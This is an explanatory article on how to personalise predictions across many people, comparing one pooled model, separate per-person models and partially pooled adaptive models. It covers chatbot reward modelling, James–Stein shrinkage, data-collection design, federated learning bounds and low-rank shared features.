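# Learning about many people with one shared model or with a separate model for each person

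## What it means to share a model across people

Personalised machine learning predicts what a particular person will prefer, choose or do, rather than what people do on average. The data usually come from many people, so the builder of such a system has to decide how much one person's data should influence predictions about another. The builder can ignore the differences between people and fit one model to everybody, or fit a separate model to each person. An option between these two is a large shared model with a small part that varies from person to person.

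The choice comes up in fields that otherwise have little in common. Companies that train chatbots ask people which of two answers they like better, and the people disagree. Chess programmers who want to imitate one club player have that player's games and little else. Psychologists model how each participant in an experiment learns or takes risks, often from a single session. Engineers who decode muscle or brain signals must account for the same intended movement producing different signals in different bodies. Motion sensors in watches raise the same difficulty, and *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) calls the change from one wearer to the next "user-induced concept drift".

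If 500 people each mark the answer they prefer in 50 pairs of chatbot answers, the system has 25,000 comparisons. What can it predict about a 501st person who has marked nothing?

Real datasets differ in how many people they include and how much data they have from each person. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people gave feedback on chatbot answers. After the filtering that *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes, it has 1,287 people with about 6 conversations each. A set of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts has only 40 people after filtering, but about 3,750 comparisons from each.

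### From comparisons to a reward model

Researchers call such comparisons pairwise preference data. They are easy to make because people don't have to score an answer or explain their taste. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often can't fully explain it.

A reward model learns from the comparisons to score new answers. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, called the reward, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Builders usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and continue its training on the comparisons, which is called fine-tuning.

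The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of answer y and r(y′) that of answer y′, then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here σ( ) is the logistic function, σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to σ², which later stands for a variance.) Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a chance of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has a chance of about 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. Because the formula gives a probability, it allows for people being inconsistent. To fit the model, a computer searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices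 most probable.

The formula leaves open whose reward r is, and that is where the arrangements part ways.

### Three arrangements

With separate models there are 500 reward functions, r₁ to r₅₀₀, each with its own parameters fitted only to one person's 50 comparisons. Statisticians call this "no pooling", and *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) calls each model a "user-specific" reward model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the approach individual reward modelling and say that in theory it gives the best possible personalisation if each person supplies enough data.

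That proviso matters a great deal. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report that a separate model for each person usually requires thousands of data points per person, and they add the cost of training and maintaining all those models. Fifty comparisons are far too few. But the figure applies to large neural networks, so it isn't a general argument against separate models. A psychologist whose model has four parameters may need only one session per participant.

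A pooled model, at the other extreme, fits a single r to all 25,000 comparisons and ignores who made each one. Most chatbot training from human feedback works this way. Dong and colleagues call the result a "vanilla" reward model, and statisticians call the approach "complete pooling". It works badly when people want opposite things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. The single r gives both answers about the same reward, which suits neither user.

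Barreto and colleagues quantify what is lost when a system has no information about who is asking. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and 49% prefer the second. The system can give everyone the first answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or mix the answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. With information about who is asking, it could please everyone. In general, suppose z(h) is the probability that person h prefers the first answer, and E is the average over people. Without information about the person, a system can give the preferred answer at an average rate no higher than the larger of E[z] and 1 − E[z]. With that information, the highest possible rate is E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller and is equal when everyone leans the same way.

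This argument assumes that each person's z is known. In practice, a builder has to estimate z from 50 comparisons, and the error from a poor estimate can outweigh the benefit of knowing z.

An adaptive model keeps one large set of parameters for everyone and adds a small set for each person. Barreto and colleagues say the shared parameters should greatly outnumber the personal ones. The personal part is called the person vector, a short list of numbers that represents one person inside the model. In recent work, the shared part often scores each answer on several features, in the same way for everybody, and the person vector records how much weight that person gives to each score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes the same form, in which all users share one set of reward directions and only their weights differ.

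Suppose answers are scored on two features, brevity and formality. Answer y scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and answer y′ scores 0 and 1. For someone with the person vector (2, 0.5), the reward is 2 for y and 0.5 for y′. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that this person prefers y with a probability of about 82%. For someone with the vector (0.5, 2), the probability is about 18%. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of people would predict a probability near 50% for everyone.

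Weights on shared features are one way to build an adaptive model. Dong and colleagues also describe a model whose input is the user's ID followed by the question, and another that learns a list of numbers for each ID and takes that list as input along with the text.

The arrangements can overlap. An adaptive model is a pooled model if every person vector is the same. If the vectors and the shared part are too large, Barreto and colleagues warn, the model may in effect become a separate, independent model for each person. Statisticians have long treated the middle ground as a compromise. *Multilevel linear models*, a textbook chapter, places it between complete pooling and no pooling.

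### Why separate models are silent about a newcomer

Fitting separate models means solving 500 unconnected problems. Person 1's comparisons fix the parameters of r₁, person 2's comparisons fix those of r₂, and so on up to r₅₀₀. If we added a model r₅₀₁ for the 501st person, every possible setting of its parameters would fit the 25,000 comparisons equally well, because none of those comparisons involves it. A newcomer's parameters would be just as undetermined with data from a million people who each made a million comparisons.

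A textbook example in Bayes Rules' *Hierarchical Models are Exciting* has the same structure. It relates finishing time to age for 36 runners who entered the same ten-mile race in several years. The newcomer is the reader, who plans to enter the race. Fitting a separate model to each runner gives 36 lines but none for the newcomer. The pooled and partially pooled models each give a line for the newcomer because both describe the population that the runners came from.

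An obvious way to serve a new user is to apply an existing user's model. Dong and colleagues did this as a baseline, because reward models fine-tuned for particular users do not by themselves handle new ones. They found the existing user whose preferences were most similar to the new user's and applied that user's model unchanged. This assumes that two people who agree on the comparisons at hand will agree on others too, an assumption that none of the separate models contains. The method also needs some comparisons from the new user to find the closest match.

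Another option is to average the probabilities that all 500 models assign for any pair of answers. This works with no data from the newcomer, but the mean depends on everybody's comparisons, and using it for person 501 assumes that person 501 resembles the other 500. It is also similar to using a pooled model. In Barreto and colleagues' formulation, a model that ignores identity estimates the average opinion of the population, and so does the mean of the separate models. Averaging and borrowing are both minimal forms of sharing.

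The definitions are more awkward to apply when separate models have a common starting point. Suppose a builder fine-tunes 500 copies of one language model, each on a single person's comparisons. All the copies start with what the original model learned from text that a great many people wrote. For person 501, the builder could use the original, which may already rank a clear answer above a garbled one. Its predictions about person 501 also come from other people's data, but from the people who wrote the text rather than from the 500. So in practice, "separate" means separate with respect to the 500 people's comparisons.

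So logic alone, without an experiment, shows that only a shared model can make predictions for a newcomer. This is a weak claim, because those predictions may be wrong. For example, if the 500 are all students at one university, the shared model may predict poorly for a retired farmer. Barreto and colleagues similarly note that the pooled model's averaging over raters is sensible only if the raters represent the people the system will serve.

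### Seen and unseen people

A person is seen if their data was used to train the shared part of a model, and unseen otherwise. A newcomer who marks a few pairs is still unseen unless someone retrains the shared part on those pairs.

"The model works on new data" can mean two things. Intra-user generalisation, as Barreto and colleagues call it, means predicting how one of the raters will choose between new answers. For example, person 37 has marked 50 pairs, and the model predicts their choice on a 51st. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population of interest, over any pair of answers. Strictly, that population includes the 500 raters, but if it runs to millions, they hardly affect the average. Barreto and colleagues estimate inter-user generalisation on people they held out of training.

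Separate models can generalize within a user but not across users, while an adaptive model can aim at both. Barreto and colleagues hold that a pooled model does neither, because it amounts to a single imaginary user with the average preferences of the population. This is a strict sense of generalization. A pooled model still makes predictions for a new person, which can be checked for accuracy, and it may be hard to beat when people agree with one another. However, it cannot give two people different predictions for the same pair.

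Unseen people also differ in how much the system knows about them. Before a new person has supplied any data, an adaptive model has its shared part but no vector for that person, and a model that learned one vector per user ID has no entry for ID 501. Someone has to choose a default vector, and the natural choice is the average of the existing ones. *Multilevel linear models* gives the statistical counterpart, in which the estimate for a group with no observations is the overall average.

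At this stage, an adaptive model's prediction isn't personal either, but it can still differ from the pooled model's. In the race example from Bayes Rules, the pooled model doesn't separate differences between runners from changes within each runner, and it shows almost no slowing with age. The model that accounts for who ran each race does show this slowing, so it predicts that a new runner will slow down too.

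The pairs a newcomer marks become adaptation examples, the few observations used to fit the model to an unseen person. Barreto and colleagues split the work into training and adaptation. Training uses the raters' plentiful data to learn the shared parameters and each rater's own vector. Adaptation uses the newcomer's scarce data to learn one more vector while the shared parameters stay fixed. Other researchers divide their data in a similar way. *One Adapts to Any* divides people into equal seen and unseen groups and reserves part of the unseen group's data for adaptation. For wearable sensors, *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* leaves out one person at a time and then adapts the model with 40% of that person's samples, so "few" can cover a large share of a person's data.

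Adaptation examples also make it possible to train r₅₀₁, the newcomer's separate model. Suppose the newcomer has marked ten pairs. A separate model must learn everything about preferences from those ten, including what people generally prefer in an answer. An adaptive model has already learned these general preferences from the 25,000 earlier comparisons, so it needs the ten only to learn where the newcomer falls among other people. How much weight it should give the ten pairs relative to the average of the other 500 people depends on how much people differ and how inconsistently each person chooses.

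## How many people, how many observations each, and how much to pool

With a small statistical model, we can calculate exactly how much weight to give a newcomer's ten pairs. The model represents each person by a single number, such as how strongly they prefer short answers to long ones, and leaves out language models and person vectors.

Each person i has a true value θᵢ, and these values follow a normal distribution across the population with mean μ and variance τ². The between-person variance τ² is large when people differ a lot. Person i supplies n observations, each equal to θᵢ plus independent random noise with variance σ². The within-person variance σ² is large when people are inconsistent. The error of an estimate is its squared distance from θᵢ, averaged over many people and many repetitions. We assume for now that the builder knows μ, τ² and σ².

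The separate estimate is the average of the person's own n observations. Averaging n independent noise terms divides their variance by n, so the expected error is σ²/n. This error doesn't depend on how much people differ, because the estimate uses nobody else's data.

The pooled estimate is μ for everyone. Its squared error for person i is (θᵢ − μ)², which averages τ² across people by the definition of variance. More observations per person don't change this average.

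Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, w × (own average) + (1 − w) × μ. Noise in the person's own average pushes this estimate away from θᵢ with weight w, and the person's distance from μ pushes it away with weight 1 − w. The two are independent, so their expected squares add up:

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

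and putting that weight back into the sum gives the error of partial pooling,

τ²σ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Take σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, so that a single observation is a poor guide to a person.

| Observations from the person (n) | Separate | Pooled | Partial pooling | Weight on own data (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

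The separate and pooled errors are equal when n = σ²/τ², which is 4 here. With fewer than four observations, ignoring the person's own data gives a lower error than relying on it alone. Partial pooling has a lower error than either from the first observation onward. For the newcomer with ten observations, w is 10/14, or about 71%.

The error of partial pooling can also be written as σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), which is the error of a separate estimate with σ²/τ² more observations. In this example, knowing the population is therefore worth four extra observations from each person. To bring the error down to 0.5, a separate estimate needs eight observations and partial pooling needs four. The benefit is still four observations at n = 40, but there it hardly reduces the error. The benefit is also smaller when people differ more. If τ² were 16, knowing the population would be worth only a quarter of an observation.

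### Learning the weight from the data

In practice the builder has to estimate μ and τ² as well. The best-known way of doing so came from a proof that Charles Stein published in the 1950s, and that *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, describes as a shock to statisticians. In 1961 Stein and his student Willard James gave a simple formula. Suppose there are k people, and each person's own average has a noise variance v, which is σ²/n in the notation above. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the k averages and their grand mean. In the version that pulls people toward the grand mean, the estimate for each person is

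grand mean + (1 − (k − 3)v/S) × (own average − grand mean)

The bracketed term estimates w. If people's averages are spread much more widely than noise alone would produce, S is large and each person's estimate stays close to their own average. If noise could explain nearly all the spread, the formula moves everyone's estimate close to the grand mean.

James and Stein proved that their estimator has a lower total expected squared error over all k people than separate averages do, whatever the true values are. This version needs at least four people. The proof requires normal noise with a known variance, but it doesn't require the true values to follow a bell curve, or even to be related. Efron and Morris (1977) stress this guarantee in an account for general readers. The gain can be large when people are alike, but it shrinks toward zero as they differ more.

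Having to estimate τ² also adds a little error. For the version that pulls toward a fixed point, the chapter gives the error as 1 + 2v/(kτ²) times what it would be if τ² were known. When τ² equals v, that is 20% more error with ten people and 0.4% more with 500.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) includes a test of James–Stein estimation on 18 major-league baseball players. Efron and Morris used each player's batting average (hits divided by times at bat) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. They rescaled the averages so that each had a noise variance of about 1. On that scale, the separate averages had a total squared error of 17.56, 3.5 times the James–Stein estimates' 5.01. The James–Stein estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

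The estimated weight on a player's own record was only 0.21. That implies a crossing point of about 170 at-bats, nearly four times what each player had, so a much cruder method should also do well here. Based on the figures in the textbook chapter, predicting .265, the group's early average, for all 18 players gives about 32% of the squared error of the separate averages, compared with 28% for James–Stein. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from not relying on averages from only 45 at-bats, and choosing the weight well adds a little more.

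People rarely supply equal amounts of data, so each person's data usually needs a different weight. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador from the blood of 5,171 people. The top city's rate was 29% above what its age mix would predict, but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and they lowered the estimate to 3.5%. They lowered the second city's estimate only from 21% to 19%, because its standard deviation was about 4 points, and it moved ahead of the first.

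The population estimate can also depend on what the builder knows about a person, such as age. The textbook chapter uses data on kidney function and age from 157 healthy volunteers to predict the kidney function of a possible donor aged 55. The only volunteer of that age scored −0.01, while a line fitted to all 157 predicts −1.46. According to the chapter, most statisticians would prefer the line's prediction. If the donor later takes the test, partial pooling can pull his result toward that prediction instead of toward the overall mean.

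### Lower total error, and worse for some

James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error across everyone, not any one person's error. In a simulation from the textbook chapter, nine of ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 runs, the average total error was 10.12 for separate estimates and 8.13 for James–Stein. James–Stein reduced the error for each of the other nine but raised it for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. The increase can be larger in bigger groups. Efron and Morris put the highest possible expected error for one member of a group of k at about k/4 times that of the separate estimate.

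They included Roberto Clemente among the 18 players because he was an unusually good hitter. He started the season at .400, and the formula lowered his estimate to about .29. He hit .346 from then on, so the lower estimate was no more accurate than his early average.

One remedy is to use the James–Stein estimate but never move anyone further than a set distance from their own average. With a limit of one standard deviation, Clemente's estimate becomes .334, and the chapter reports that the limit loses only about 10% of the advantage in the baseball example. Efron and Morris analysed a limit that keeps 80% of the improvement over separate estimates. It reduces the highest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for a separate estimate.

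But the limit made the estimate for Munson worse. He started at .178 and then hit .316, and he had the largest error under every method. His estimate needed to be pulled in further than the limit allowed, so his error (the plain distance, not squared here) rose from 1.08 to 1.49. A limit of this kind protects people who really are unusual but gives worse estimates for people who only look unusual so far, and 45 at-bats are too few to show that Clemente was the first kind and Munson the second.

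### Spending 400 observations

Now suppose that the builder can afford 400 observations in total and wants to learn μ. With m people and n observations each, the average of all the observations has the variance

τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

The first term comes from which people happened to take part, and the second from noise in their answers. However the builder divides the budget, mn is 400, so the second term stays at 4/400 = 0.01. The first term depends only on the number of people. With 400 people and one observation each, the total is 0.0125. With 100 people and four each, it is 0.02, and with 10 people and forty each, it is 0.11. Even unlimited observations from the same 10 people would only reduce the total to 0.1.

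The designs differ less for a newcomer than those numbers suggest. Before the newcomer supplies any data, the expected error is τ² plus the variance of the estimated μ, which is 1.0125, 1.02 and 1.11 for the three designs. Most of that error comes from the newcomer's own distance from the mean. Once the newcomer supplies data, errors in the estimated μ matter even less, because it gets less weight. But a real shared model has to learn far more than one mean from the 400 observations, so the choice of design can matter more there.

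Barreto and colleagues reach a similar result for predicting preferences. Their model takes a person and a pair of answers and predicts which answer that person prefers. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how bad each prediction is. They ask how far the average loss on the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population. For m raters with n comparisons each, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

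(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ]

W is the variance in loss across comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters. B is the variance in average loss from one rater to another. The symbol g stands for ln(2/δ), which increases with the confidence required and is about 3.69 for 95% confidence.

The proof first averages each rater's losses into one number. Comparisons from the same rater share that rater's tastes, so they aren't independent, but the m averages are. Each average has variance W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far the mean of independent bounded numbers can differ from its expected value, then gives the bound. When m is large, the bound is close to the square root of 2g(W/n + B)/m. Apart from the factor 2g, the quantity under the root is the budget formula, with losses in place of true values.

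More comparisons per rater shrink W/n but don't change B, so with m fixed, the bound stays above zero however large n gets. More raters shrink both parts, and the bound falls to zero at a rate of 1/√m whatever n is. If W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, which keeps the ratio of four to one, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.034 for 400 raters with one comparison each, 0.053 for 100 with four each, and 0.275 for 10 with forty each. Giving those 10 raters infinitely many comparisons would lower it only to 0.273.

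For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one comparison per rater. Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are training examples, though they acknowledge this may not be feasible. The bound holds for a single model chosen in advance. When the builder searches through many models for the best one, g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models.

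### What one answer per person hides

Following that advice literally would make partial pooling difficult. With one observation per person, the data follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² + σ², so we can estimate only the sum of the two variances. If the sum is 5, τ² could be 1 and σ² 4, so that a person's single observation should get a weight of 0.2, or τ² could be 4 and σ² 1, so that the weight should be 0.8. Adding more people would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't help us choose between these two cases. Efron and Morris avoided this problem because each player's average came from 45 at-bats, and the noise variance can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

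With two observations from each person, we can estimate σ² and τ² separately. The difference between two observations from the same person doesn't depend on θᵢ, and its variance is 2σ², which gives us σ². Subtracting σ² from the total variance leaves τ².

The same ambiguity affects Barreto and colleagues' example of 51% against 49%. Suppose a builder asks each of a million people once, and 51% choose the first answer. At least three kinds of population could produce this result. If 51% of people always choose the first answer and the rest always choose the second, a system that knew each person could match their choice every time, while a pooled system would match it 51% of the time. If everybody is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer with a probability of 51%, knowing the person gains nothing. If half the people choose the first answer 70% of the time and the other half choose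 it 32% of the time, knowing the person raises the share of choices the system matches from 51% to 69%.

Asking each person the same question twice can show whether people have fixed tastes or are nearly indifferent, which one answer per person cannot show. People with fixed tastes would give the same answer both times, while nearly indifferent people would do so only about half the time.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, study how well one can learn the way tastes vary across a large population from a few answers per person. Each person has their own probability of answering yes and answers t times. The goal is to estimate the distribution of those probabilities across people, and the error is how far probability must be shifted to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. When t is small compared with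 the logarithm of the number of people, the best achievable error is on the order of 1/t, so more answers per person reduce it but more people do not.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves that a few answers from each person can be enough to recover the set of true probabilities accurately, even when they are too few to recover any one person's. The paper suggests using that set as the starting point for estimates about individuals, which is partial pooling without assuming a bell curve.

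In the normal model, the best design for learning τ² is quite different from the best design for learning μ. The usual estimate of τ² compares the spread of people's averages with the spread of each person's own observations. For 400 observations with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, standard formulas give these values:

| Design | Variance of the estimate of μ | Standard error of the estimate of τ² |
|---|---|---|
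| 400 people, 1 each | 0.0125 | no estimate |
| 200 people, 2 each | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| 100 people, 4 each | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 50 people, 8 each | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 10 people, 40 each | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Four to eight observations per person work best for estimating τ², and going from one observation per person to four makes the estimate of μ only slightly less accurate. Ten people is a bad choice for estimating either one.

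Person vectors raise the requirement further. If a vector has ten weights, one comparison rules out some combinations of them but leaves infinitely many others. Barreto and colleagues account for this when they apply the bound to new people. They treat adaptation as part of the model, which first collects several adaptation examples from each person, then fits a vector to them, and only then makes the prediction that counts toward n. Under that reading, n = 1 means one comparison in addition to the adaptation examples, so each person answers many more than one question.

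If recruiting a person costs as much as asking r questions, asking each person √(rσ²/τ²) questions gives the best estimate of μ for a given budget. With σ²/τ² = 4 and r = 25, that is ten questions each.

### When everyone agrees

At the opposite extreme, everyone has the same preferences. Barreto and colleagues compare a set of models that ignore identity with a larger set that adds models that treat people differently. When everyone agrees, the best model in the larger set is also in the smaller one, so the extra flexibility can't lower the best achievable loss. But it generally makes the bound larger, because the builder is choosing among more models. Reaching the same accuracy may therefore take more data.

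The James–Stein estimate doesn't assume in advance that people are alike, and the error this adds when they are alike can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that all k people have the same true value and the builder's fixed point happens to equal it. Using the fixed point for everyone then gives no error, while separate estimates have a total error of k, in units of the noise variance. Efron and Morris give the total error of the James–Stein estimate as 2, however many people there are. For 18 people, that is 2 compared with 18 for separate estimates. A neural network with a vector for each person is not guaranteed to add so little error.

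When people disagree, the comparison can instead favor models that account for who is asking. These models can reach a lower loss, and Barreto and colleagues add that they may also make the loss more even across people, which lowers B. The bound might still be larger because these models are more flexible. Barreto and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile when disagreement is substantial, since the best achievable loss can fall a great deal.

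### Mixing personal and population data

In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that a version of the crossing point carries over from the normal model, which has one number per person, to richer models. In federated learning, many phones or other devices train a model together while each person's data stay on their own device. Chen and colleagues measure disagreement by R², the average squared distance between each person's best parameters and the average of those parameters over people. R² corresponds to τ² in the normal model. The threshold is m/N, where m is the number of people and N the total number of observations, which equals one over the number of observations per person. Up to a constant factor, a single global model has the best worst-case guarantee of any method when R² is below the threshold, and purely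 local training has the best when R² is above it.

The theorem holds only up to a constant factor, so partial pooling can still do better. In the normal model, the better of the separate and pooled estimates has at most twice the error of partial pooling, and exactly twice at the crossing point. A factor of two doesn't affect the theorem, but it can mean that a user has to answer eight questions instead of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods could do better in practice. Their proof also assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Still, the theorem supports the simple approach of training both kinds of model, comparing them on test data and keeping the better one, which requires no estimate of R².

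*Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) analyses the options between a local model for each person and one global model, starting with bounds for these two extremes. For a local model, the excess error is on the order of √(d/n), where d measures how many different patterns the model could fit and n is the person's number of samples. Phone keyboards that predict the next word have hundreds of samples per user and a d in the millions, so this bound is too large to be useful. For a global model, n becomes the total number of samples, which makes the first term small. But the bound gains a second term for the mismatch between the person and the population, and no amount of data removes it. These two terms correspond to σ²/n and τ².

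One way to combine the two is to train on a mixture, with weight λ on the person's own data and 1 − λ on everyone's. The error from having limited data is then proportional to

√( λ²/n + (1 − λ)²/N )

This expression is smallest at λ = n/(n + N). For a person with 50 comparisons and a population with 25,000, that is 0.002, which would give the person's own data almost no weight. The expression leaves out the mismatch, which is the reason to choose a larger λ. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm tries several values of λ for each person and chooses among them by cross-validation, which tests each value on data held back from fitting.

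Another way is to average the predictions of a local model and a central one, again with a weight for each person. The bound for this method requires the total amount of data to be large compared with the complexity of the central model, and the average amount per person to be large compared with the complexity of the local model. The second requirement is a reason to keep the local model small.

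They also show that the central and local models should be trained together. In their example, half the people always produce the same value and the other half produce every value equally often. A simple local model predicts the first half perfectly, so the central model only needs to describe the second half. A central model trained alone on everyone learns a blend of the two groups and predicts the second half badly.

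A third option is to sort people into groups and fit one model to each group. Mansour and colleagues' bound requires the average number of samples per person to exceed only the logarithm of the number of groups, because each person's samples just have to be enough to choose a group. Each group as a whole must still supply enough data to fit its model.

One experiment compared the methods on artificial data from 100 users who fell into four groups but also had individual habits. With 10 samples per user, the test loss was 3.7 for the global model, 3.6 for mixing data, 3.0 for grouping and 2.4 for averaging models. With 1,000 samples per user, averaging models was still the best at 2.1, but mixing data had improved to 2.2 and overtaken grouping at 2.8. The global model's loss was still close to 3.7. The results don't include a purely local model, so it is unclear how much of the advantage at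 1,000 samples a separate model for each user would have had by itself.

Mansour and colleagues used handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people. They trained the global model on 2,500 of them and left out the other 900, who still supplied examples for fitting their personal part. When the researchers split the people in the dataset's original order, the global model was right 85.2% of the time for seen people and 73.5% for unseen people. Averaging models raised these figures to 93.3% and 91.2%. When they shuffled the people before splitting them, the global model was about equally accurate for both groups, at 83.1% and 82.9%. The original order had apparently put a different kind of writer among the last 900, and personal data made up for most of that difference.

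## Building features that all people share

The previous section's formulas describe each person by one number, but people who judge chatbot answers differ in more than one respect. Suppose each answer has 1,000 input features, such as word counts or numbers that a language model computes from the text, and a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of them. The builder has 50 observations from each of 5,000 people, or 250,000 in total. A separate linear model for each person needs 1,000 weights, so the models together have 5,000,000 unknowns, or 20 for every observation.

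Suppose that people differ in only ten ways. The 1,000 inputs then combine into ten shared features, each a weighted sum of the inputs, and each person needs only ten weights. Defining the features takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 numbers, and the weights for 5,000 people add 5,000 × 10 = 50,000. That makes 60,000 unknowns, with about four observations for each. A new person with 50 observations needs only ten weights fitted instead of 1,000.

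We can also picture this as a table with a row for each person and a column for each input. If people differ in only ten ways, the full 5,000 × 1,000 table is the product of a 5,000 × 10 table of person vectors and a 10 × 1,000 table of features. Such a table has rank 10, so this kind of sharing is called "low-rank". Recommender systems have long predicted people's ratings of items they haven't seen this way. They can work from a complete list of items, such as a service's films, but nobody can list every answer a chatbot might give. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the list with a function that computes the features from the text.

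### What sharing does to the error

How much the newcomer gains depends on how well the builder can learn the features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse a two-step procedure. It first fits the features and everyone's weights together by least squares. It then freezes the features and fits only the newcomer's weights. With d inputs, k features, m people who supply n observations each and a newcomer who supplies q, the newcomer's excess prediction error is on the order of

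dk/(mn) + k/q

The first term is the error from learning the features, which contain dk numbers and are fitted using all mn observations. The second is the error from learning the newcomer's k weights from q observations. Without sharing, the error is on the order of d/q. In the example, with q = 50, the error is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24 with sharing and 20 without, in units of the noise variance. These numbers are rough because the expressions leave out constants and logarithms, but they differ by a factor of about 80.

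Du and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear features, including those of neural networks. A measure of the network's complexity replaces dk, while the newcomer's term is still k/q. More complex shared features therefore require more data from the people in the training set, but not from the newcomer.

In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) reach a similar bound, dk²/(mn) + k/q, with a simple method. For each observation, they make a table of the products of every pair of inputs and multiply it by the square of the person's response. They average these tables over all observations and keep the k directions in which the average is largest. If one person likes brevity and another dislikes it, their responses cancel in an ordinary average. Squaring removes the sign, so both people add to the evidence that brevity matters. The method can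 recover the features even when nobody has supplied enough data to fit their own weights.

The squaring step needs responses that vary in size, such as ratings. A comparison has only two outcomes, and if we code them as +1 and −1, both square to 1. When people's tastes on a feature cancel out, a builder can learn that feature from comparisons only by knowing which choices came from the same person. For example, two choices can reveal that people who like brevity tend to dislike formality only if we know that one person made both.

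*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) analyses when learning shared features beats learning each task alone. Its result is less favourable than the later ones. Du and colleagues describe its bound as 1/√m + 1/√q, leaving out the features' complexity. The first term depends only on the number of people, so more observations from each person don't reduce it, as in Barreto and colleagues' bound. Maurer and colleagues also gave an example in which no method can do better if we assume only that people are random draws from a population. Du and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues get a faster rate because they also assume that the training people together cover every relevant direction.

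### When nobody in the training data goes in some direction

Suppose two features matter, brevity and formality, and everyone in the training data weights them equally. Some people have the person vector (2, 2), and others have (−1, −1). A single feature, brevity plus formality, then predicts all their choices perfectly. A newcomer who wants short, casual answers has the vector (1, −1). If brevity and formality vary independently and by the same amount across answers, the newcomer's best weight on the combined feature is zero. The model then predicts a 50% chance that the newcomer will prefer either answer in a pair, and adding more adaptation examples won't improve its predictions.

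Tripuraneni and colleagues state more generally that if the training people's vectors span only k − 1 of the k directions, the observations contain no information about the last feature, so it cannot be recovered. Du and colleagues require somewhat more than the bare minimum of variation. They scale the person vectors to have a length of about 1, so with 5,000 people the squared lengths add up to about 5,000, or 500 per direction if spread equally over ten directions. They require even the weakest direction to get at least some fixed fraction of that equal share.

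Learning ten features therefore requires at least ten people whose vectors point in different directions. Even a million people would not be enough if they all tied brevity to formality. The builder also can't detect the missing feature from the training data, because adding it would not improve the model's fit.

Du and colleagues place a similar condition on the inputs. The training people's questions must vary in every way that the newcomer's questions do. If a varied group of raters all judged news summaries, the builder might still lack the features that matter for poems.

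### Why separately trained networks don't line up

We can compare separate linear models if they use the same 1,000 inputs. Weight 37 belongs to the same input in every model, so subtracting or averaging two people's weights makes sense. Neural networks compute their own internal features, and training two networks separately does not ensure that they arrange those features in the same way.

Suppose two people have the same reward, 2 × brevity + 0.5 × formality, and each has a small network with two internal units. In the first network, unit 1 measures brevity and unit 2 measures formality. In the second, the units are swapped. Both networks compute the correct reward for every answer. If we average them weight by weight, each unit measures half of brevity plus half of formality, and both output weights become 1.25. The averaged network's reward is 1.25 × brevity + 1.25 × formality, so it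 no longer gives brevity more weight than formality, although both people do.

Networks can also mix features. The same reward equals 1.25 × (brevity + formality) + 0.75 × (brevity − formality), so a model whose features are those two mixtures would give this person the vector (1.25, 0.75) instead of (2, 0.5). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* gives the general rule for linear features. Multiplying the features by any invertible matrix and the person vectors by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged.

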